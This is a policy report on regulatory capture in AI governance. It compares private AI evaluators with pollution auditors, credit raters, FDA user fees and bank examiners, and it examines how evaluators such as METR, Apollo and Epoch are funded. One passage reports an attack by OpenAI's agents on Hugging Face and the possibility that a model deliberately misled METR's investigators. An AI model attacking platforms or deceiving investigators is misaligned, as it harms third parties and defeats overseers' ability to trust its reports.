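Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means steering officials towards some problems or solutions and away from others, for example by framing AI policy as a race against China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Experts raised the effect of industry figures' status in seven interviews, but nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described in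 finance.

These counts show which channels the experts considered important, not how often companies used each channel or whether it changed a policy. The interviewer gave the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The sample was small, and the researchers found some experts through referrals from people they knew. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about its influence.

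The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest required. Across the interviews, Wei and colleagues counted 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. An official who relaxes a safety rule to encourage innovation would serve one of these goals at the expense of another. Applying the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard to AI may therefore be harder than finding evidence of lobbying.

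Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most frequent were attempts to influence public debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law. The most common justification given by the companies and officials involved was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure its extent. News coverage depends on what journalists find and choose to report. Some instances also fall outside the stricter definition of capture. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has not steered the regulator unless it also persuades officials to overlook the violation.

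In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few writers have examined the problem in detail. He warns about how companies could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, but does not measure whether they have.

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a more direct test of whether companies overwhelm US regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited.

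Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

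Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of the citations to commenters' own organisations' work. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. If relying on one's own evidence is a route to information capture, organisations outside industry can use it too.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. But they compared comments of equal length, whereas Wagner was worried about the total volume, and businesses submitted more of the comments in the sample than any other group. The study also could not measure how the comments affected regulators, because many of the proceedings had not yet led to a rule. Companies can also reach officials in private meetings, which leave no filed citations to study.

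So far, these studies provide much better evidence that AI companies try to influence policy than that they have moved it against the public interest.

### Game models of AI regulators

Some researchers have used game theory to study what would make an AI regulator do its job. In an evolutionary game, players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, and researchers calculate which strategies spread. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to be strict or lenient.

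In their main examples, a developer earns 4 when users adopt its system and spends 0.5 on making it safe. If a strict regulator catches it selling an unsafe system, it loses 1.5. The regulator also earns 4 when users adopt the system, for instance because a tax on AI sales funds it. Being strict costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5, but it receives a reward, *r*, for catching an unsafe developer. These payoffs give the regulator the following results:

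| Users | Developer | Strict regulator earns | Lenient regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| Always adopt | Unsafe | 3 + *r* | 4 |
| Adopt only under a strict regulator | Safe | 3.5 | 0 |
| Adopt only under a strict regulator | Unsafe | 3 + *r* | 0 |

If users always adopt, the tax on sales gives the regulator no reason to be strict, because it collects 4 either way. A reward for catching unsafe developers helps if *r* is more than 1, but only while there are unsafe developers to catch. Once developers behave safely, a lenient regulator earns more than a strict one. Developers can then earn 4 instead of 3.5 by becoming unsafe again.

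The tax works better if users refuse to adopt AI under a lenient regulator, because the regulator then loses its income when it stops enforcing the rules. But this too depends on the cost of enforcement. When Buscemi and colleagues tried a cost of 5 instead of 0.5, a strict regulator facing safe developers would lose 1, so it would do better to be lenient and earn nothing.

In the original mathematical version, users who did not take regulators' reputations into account usually adopted AI from unsafe developers under lenient regulators. Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play the users, developers and regulators. When users could take regulators' reputations into account, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o moved towards adoption, strict regulation and safe development in single-round games. Agents based on Mistral Large mostly declined to trust AI. Both models are now old, and the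 difference between them suggests that the results reflect the models more than how real regulators would behave.

Users also need some way to find out whether a regulator is strict. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to a model of users, developers and regulators. These commentators can pay to investigate either developers or regulators. If they reliably expose unsafe developers, users can avoid those developers without a regulator's help, and the regulator in the model has no financial reason to be strict. If they reliably expose lenient regulators instead, those regulators lose their income because users stop adopting AI.

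These games leave out the main concern of capture theory because the developer cannot pay the regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), a related study of private AI regulators, acknowledges this omission and warns that companies might reward regulators for approving their systems, possibly with more than any government offered. In the table, a payment worth more than 3.5 from a safe developer would make a regulator lenient even if users were attentive. A safe developer would have little reason to pay this, but an unsafe one might offer more than 3 + *r* if enough money were at stake.

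### Whether safety rules serve the incumbents

Some critics argue that safety rules can be a route to capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for new technologies tend to entrench established companies, and that existing general law can deal with most of the harms. R Street, a US think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. Baptists supported bans on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from the illegal sales that followed. R Street compares people worried about AI safety to the Baptists, whose sincerity gives cover to the bootleggers, in this case companies that want protection from competitors.

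Even a useful rule can favour large companies over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's example of US drug approval. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective protects patients, but large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. Similarly, the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis were meant to make banks safer but led many smaller banks to close.

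However, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition. One of them said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model can cost a billion dollars, because few newcomers could afford to compete anyway. Interviewees also said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, which would be surprising if their members saw those rules as valuable protection from competition.

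This reply has weaknesses. Another of the three experts thought that developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason is out of date now that the leading developers have large businesses to defend. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match it.

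The capture objection may also lead to the wrong remedy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a central government regulator. But Wei and colleagues point out that companies can capture private auditors and standards bodies too. Carpenter and Moss complain that critics often respond to alleged capture by trying to abolish the regulator when they could protect it.

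A rule can spare small companies by applying only above a threshold, as California's Senate Bill 53 does with computing power. But companies also lobby to change thresholds. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its threshold, so that fewer advanced models would face the stricter requirements. Raising a threshold could help a newcomer compete and also let a large developer avoid scrutiny. Whether it amounts to capture depends on who sought it, whether their efforts changed the law, and which dangerous models the new threshold left out.

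## What happens when inspectors are paid by those they inspect

Nobody can say for certain what AI policy would look like without the industry's influence, so capture is hard to prove. In some older fields, researchers can check an inspector's judgment, for example by measuring a factory's pollution a second time or seeing whether a company with a good credit rating later failed to pay its debts. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India.

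### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to cause serious pollution. Under this auditee-pays model, each plant chose and paid a private firm to audit it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

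The scheme required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet when *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) asked regulators, auditors and plants about it, all of them agreed that its information was unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a full one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator did not follow them up, but lost.

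Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half for the new system in the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
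- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

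Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent measurements.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, they reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Repeat checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. If plants had clustered just under the limit because they cleaned up only as far as the law required, the repeat checks would have found the same clustering.

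Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

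About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. A plant slightly over the limit received a closure notice or lost its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for a plant more than ten times over. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the effect, though the researchers had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

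The experiment tested the four changes together because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of them to achieve little alone. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract work. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeated the readings. Random assignment would also not help much if the auditors' fee was too low to cover the measurements.

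Two comparisons give some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on their accuracy. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. But neither comparison was randomized, and neither isolates the effect of who pays. The experiment is strong evidence against letting plants choose and pay unsupervised auditors, but much weaker evidence that changing the payer would be enough.

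Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. These figures rest on strong assumptions, and the trial lasted only two years. In a longer trial, the people doing the repeat checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay its debts, so it is harder to show that a rating was too generous than to show that a pollution reading was false. The US agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). Between those changes, issuers paid for Moody's ratings while investors paid for S&P's ratings of the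 same bonds.

In the full study, published a year later, Jiang and colleagues used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, meaning those expected to bring it higher fees or those with lower credit quality. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too.

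The higher ratings may still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the switches at both agencies and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors. This would mean that S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh. Companies may be more willing to share information with an agency they pay, which could explain the improvement. Defaults are a better test of accuracy than a comparison with Moody's ratings, because Moody's was already charging issuers.

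More recent evidence is less favourable to the rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades.

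Charging investors for ratings also creates conflicts of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to be rated well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings tend to favour the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

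A rating agency may also earn money from a company by selling it other services. In 2015 Moody's had $2.3 billion in ratings-related revenue and $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, which describes the income from other services as a continuing source of conflict. A rule about who pays for ratings would not affect that income. Accenture's other business with Anthropic raises the same problem.

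### Fees and deadlines in US drug review

Government regulators often fund their work by charging user fees to the firms they regulate. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States cannot punish the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by taking the medicine to another regulator. But the industry as a whole can still ask for something in return for its money.

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, describe it as a bargain between the FDA, Congress and interest groups. Drug companies would pay for more FDA staff, and in return they and patients would get faster decisions. The FDA had to complete nine in ten reviews within six months for priority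 drugs and 12 months for standard ones. Congress shortened the standard limit to 10 months in 1997. If the FDA missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that it needed to pay its staff.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes in a letter to the journal, but wrote that the FDA's records also had errors and that the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, in which 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying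 a few could noticeably change the result.

The 2012 study used more years of data, covering 1,034 new drugs approved from 1950 to 2008, and began with the timing of decisions. The deadlines clearly affected when drugs were approved. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to receive it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress changed the deadline.

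Carpenter and colleagues then tracked 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. If 10 percent of other drugs received one, about 27 percent of these would. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but such withdrawals are rare, so by the usual statistical standard the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

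The likely explanation is that the FDA hurried the last steps of its reviews. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors also found that the agency rushed to finalise drug labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee.

Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so are more likely to reach the deadline. The study allowed for several signs of difficulty, including how many drugs already treated the same disease, but it could not rule this out. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the study omitted obvious confounding factors and had several clear errors in its data. When they corrected the data and added plausible factors, the link with safety was neither robust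 nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also led a response to the 2008 study, so much of this dispute was between the same people. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, but it remains unsettled whether they made those drugs less safe.

Even a firm link between approval near a deadline and drug safety would be evidence about deadlines rather than fees. The FDA approved all 337 drugs after it began collecting fees, so comparing those approved near a deadline with the rest cannot show what the fees did. Congress could have set the same deadlines for an agency funded entirely by taxes, or introduced fees without deadlines. The fees may even have made reviews safer by paying for more reviewers.

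The fees gave the companies that paid them bargaining power, and Congress had to renew the arrangement in 1997, 2002 and 2007. The arrangement also rewarded speed more reliably than quality. A missed deadline was obvious immediately and could cost the FDA money, whereas a poor decision might take years to damage its reputation, if it ever did.

Faster drug reviews had benefits. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. For someone with a serious illness, getting an effective drug 14 months sooner could matter far more than a small increase in the risk of a later safety warning. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. But they quote an AIDS activist who came to regret the push for faster approval, because it had put drugs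 with known toxic effects on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

### Bank examiners who take turns

US banks have more choice of regulator than drug companies do. A bank can choose a national or state charter, which determines who supervises it. JPMorgan Chase, for example, switched its main bank from a national charter to a state one and later switched back. State agencies typically charge the banks they supervise, so they could lose income if strict supervision drove banks to switch charters. But simply comparing banks under strict and lenient agencies would be misleading, since risky banks might choose lenient supervision.

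The Riegle Act of 1994 allowed researchers to avoid this problem. It made state and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, to spare the banks two examinations in the same year. The order does not depend on how well a bank is doing, so on average both supervisors should find it in similar condition.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks. It used examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The difference was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most to an examiner's judgement. Banks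 also reported more bad loans, larger capital reserves and lower profits under federal supervision, probably because the examiners had made them deal with problems. The study may understate the gap between federal and state ratings, because banks seem to have tidied their accounts a little before federal examinations.

Agarwal and colleagues found evidence against the idea that alternating between state and federal supervisors works well, with one doing a quick check and the other a thorough one. State examiners became more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need close inspection. States with a larger gap in leniency had more bank failures, and a larger gap at a particular bank made it more likely to fail later. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* concludes, slightly more cautiously, that such differences "may" make regulation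 less effective.

Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation for the leniency between drafts. In a 2012 version, they attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture and to the characteristics of supervisory staff. In March that year, the state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent them comments. In the 2013 version, they thank the association, many academics and anonymous referees for their feedback. They report no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job. They found that local unemployment had the largest effect on leniency, and that shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed.

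A supervisor who spares a struggling bank to protect local jobs may be wrong but is not necessarily captured by the bank, since jobs are also part of the public interest. If the bank fails, taxpayers elsewhere may bear some of the cost.

The study also cannot show that fees made state examiners lenient, because state and federal agencies differ in many other ways. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines funding directly. Fee schedules are useful for this if the rate changes at a certain bank size. Two banks just either side of that size would be very similar, but growth at one would bring the agency more money than growth at the other. If examiners consistently treated the two differently, the fee would be a more likely reason than local politics or a lack of staff.

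### How AI evaluation compares

Inspectors in all these fields depend to some extent on the organisations they inspect, but under quite different conditions. The table compares them with private AI evaluators.

| Inspector | Who chooses it | Can the inspected organisation go elsewhere? | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | Yes | Rarely |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Researchers, at random | No | Repeat readings, usually within weeks |
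| Credit rating agency | Usually the bond issuer | Often | Defaults, sometimes years later |
| US drug regulator | The law | No | Harm to patients after approval |
| US bank examiner | The law, in rotation | Only by changing charter | The next examination, or a bank failure |
| Private AI evaluator | Usually the developer | Yes, or it can use nobody | Rarely |

A developer can choose its evaluator even if it pays nothing, because it controls access to the model. An evaluator paid from a neutral pool would therefore be in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor who was paid centrally but not assigned at random. The evaluator would still have a reason to be known as easy to work with.

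Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Dozens of audit firms there could take the same standard measurements, but only a few AI evaluators can run tests such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators also need time to understand a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may work better where an inspector has to learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing.

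Gujarat's plants could change auditors, but the law required them to have an audit. The penalty for not having one was closure and the loss of water and electricity, although about 30 percent of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year, some of them claiming to be exempt. Most AI developers are not legally required to use an outside evaluator, so an evaluator that insists on difficult terms may lose the work to a more lenient rival, or nobody may evaluate the model at all.

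A regulator with a legal monopoly, like the FDA, would not have this problem. It might still have to accept conditions in return for industry fees. Faster reviews would be an obvious condition, since companies are racing to release models. AI evaluators already work to tight schedules without such an agreement.

The greatest difference may be in how errors come to light. Some AI tests could have an equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings, in which a second team runs the same tasks on the same version of a model with the same access. But this would not work for an overall judgement that the risk of a catastrophe is low. If an evaluator puts the chance of a disaster in the next year at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50, the year will most likely pass without one, and the evaluator will appear to have been right. Researchers can judge a rating agency by how a large number of bonds performed,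 but there are only a few frontier developers, and a comparable record for AI would require disasters to happen.

More accurate reports may also have little effect on developers unless they face a credible threat of penalties. Such a threat seems to have led Gujarat's dirtiest plants to cut their pollution.

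## Who pays the outside evaluators of AI models

Private evaluators of AI models are funded by donations, fees from developers, investors and a few government contracts. Some also get free use of the models they test. An evaluator that refuses fees from developers avoids the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, where auditors were paid by those they audited. But a developer can still influence the evaluator by giving or withholding other things, such as free use of its models, and the evaluator's donors may have interests of their own.

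### Evaluators that rely on donors

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from its contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office.

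METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024 the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Contributions to METR for 2024 totalled $13.6 million. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, more than five times its 2024 contributions in half the time. However, donors may pay these commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income has probably grown less than this comparison suggests.

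METR's funding page names donors but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much of METR's work would stop if a donor left. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), publishes the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, which lets outsiders see its dependence on large donors but doesn't reduce it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling about $34.6 million, of which $22.7 million is from October 2026.

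Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave, has appealed for donations on the funding site Manifund. In *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, it says it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff. Donors to such a group have to help it match salaries at some of the world's best-paying employers, which favours very rich donors over many small ones.

Nonprofits also differ over which payments they will accept. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives and took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges developers market rates where practical because it doesn't want to subsidise them. But it caps income from for-profit developers at 10 percent of its yearly revenue,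 according to *We are committed to transparency*.

FAR.AI's argument about subsidy is reasonable, since donors who fund a free evaluation are covering a cost that a very rich company could bear. The cap on developer payments also limits the financial risk of a dispute, because FAR.AI would lose no more than a tenth of its revenue even if every developer stopped paying at once.

### Evaluators that sell their work

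Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models pursue hidden aims, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo turns down work if the fee depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its research. It does not take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation.

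Apollo Research used to rely more on philanthropy, including a grant of about $2.2 million described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, arguing that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It also raised money from investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to develop products, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents.

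Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. It could therefore be evaluating a developer's models while trying to sell that developer its monitoring software, much as Moody's sells other services to companies it rates. The four rules do not mention product sales, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that embedded evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. On a strict reading, Apollo could not serve as an embedded evaluator at any developer that became a large customer.

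Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is the first to hold the seat. The other two directors could still outvote him unless his seat carries a veto.

Goodfire is further from METR's approach, because a developer owns part of it. The company sells tools for understanding what happens inside AI models, and an evaluator could use them to check whether a model is concealing dangerous behaviour. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic among the investors in its 2025 funding round, alongside the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, which had also invested in Anthropic. It was Anthropic's first investment in another startup, according to PYMNTS's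 *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the investment reflected a belief that such research was among the best ways to make models understandable.

That is a sensible reason to invest, and Anthropic's share of Goodfire's profits would hardly matter to a company of its size. The more serious concern is what Goodfire might do to please a prestigious investor if it ever had to assess Anthropic's models. Goodfire now has other sources of money, having raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Chowdhry, 2026, *Goodfire*), so it could afford to lose Anthropic's support more easily than a year earlier.

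Some evaluators work for companies that use AI rather than companies that make it. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, is one of many firms that evaluate AI systems for clients. A client deciding whether to buy a system has more reason than its developer to want problems found. But clients can normally test only systems that are already on sale, so these evaluations cannot replace checks before release.

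### Free credits for an investigation

METR refuses money from AI developers but accepts free use of their models. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

METR needed the credits because it had more than 70,000 messages to read, exchanged by about 1,200 agents. It had planned to finish in two days but took six. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

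The credits were worth as much as a whole limited audit, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. They probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000 to provide, since that is presumably what a customer would have paid.

METR could now afford to buy such credits, at least occasionally, because $400,000 is less than 1 percent of its new commitments. Buying the credits would have avoided the gift, but METR would still have been using OpenAI's model to examine how OpenAI's agents behaved. The alternative was to use another company's model, but OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to process its internal records.

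### The value of being invited back

Almost everyone who writes rules for evaluators agrees that a fee should not depend on the result. But a developer that pays a fixed fee can still hire a different evaluator next time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 for a review, whatever it concludes, and may later order four more at the same price. The evaluator has a 90 percent chance of getting that work if its report is mild and a 60 percent chance if it is harsh. A harsh report therefore costs the evaluator an average of 0.3 × $1.6 million, or $480,000, in future fees, which is more than it earns for the review itself.

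An evaluator that charges nothing faces the same trade-off if it wants further access. METR's account of its pilot with four developers describes a possible example. METR held back some unflattering claims and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Those comparisons might have been the most useful part of the report for a regulator deciding which company to examine first or a customer choosing between two products. There can be good scientific reasons to leave them out, such as when companies supply different kinds of information, but METR mentioned the omission while explaining how its need for strong working relationships had affected the pilot.

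Donor funding can counter the pressure to go easy on developers. METR raised its $71 million in a period when it published several criticisms of developers, including its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. This does not show that donors paid for criticism, but the criticism clearly did not deter them. An evaluator that relies on developers' fees lacks this counterweight unless its customers also want a reputation for accepting tough reviews.

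### FrontierMath and late disclosure

An evaluator can disclose its funding so readers can decide how much to trust its results. Epoch AI failed to do this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems that it introduced in November 2024.

The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back to check results independently.

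Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about its partnership with OpenAI. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had finished its own evaluation.

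When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 percent of the problems. This did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because Epoch used a different selection of problems, and OpenAI may have tested a different version of the model with more computing power. But people who had learned of the funding late had less reason to accept these explanations.

Epoch promised to tell contributors more clearly at the start who was paying for a project and who could see the data. Its list of funders now includes even a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath, dated March 2025. These changes address secrecy, but they do not stop a developer from paying for a benchmark and seeing the answers. Access to the answers gives the developer a much more direct way to distort a score than funding alone.

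### A simulation of paid advantages

Evaluators that run public rankings can also sell developers ways to improve their position. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simulated market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to explore what might happen if evaluators did this. The researchers had in mind businesses such as Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers and also publishes leaderboards.

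The simulation contains six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In each simulated month, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. Consumers and funders then respond to what they can see. They can't observe a model's true abilities, so a misleading score can attract customers and funding.

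In the version with a conflict of interest, developers pay the evaluator a fee for each submission out of their research budgets. They can submit several times and keep the best result, and they can also pay for early access. Suppose two equally good models each score 70 on average, but individual results vary by chance. A developer that buys four attempts might get 67, 69, 71 and 74 and publish the 74. A rival that can afford only one attempt will publish 70 on average. Funders may then mistake the gap for a difference in quality and give more money to the developer that was already richer.

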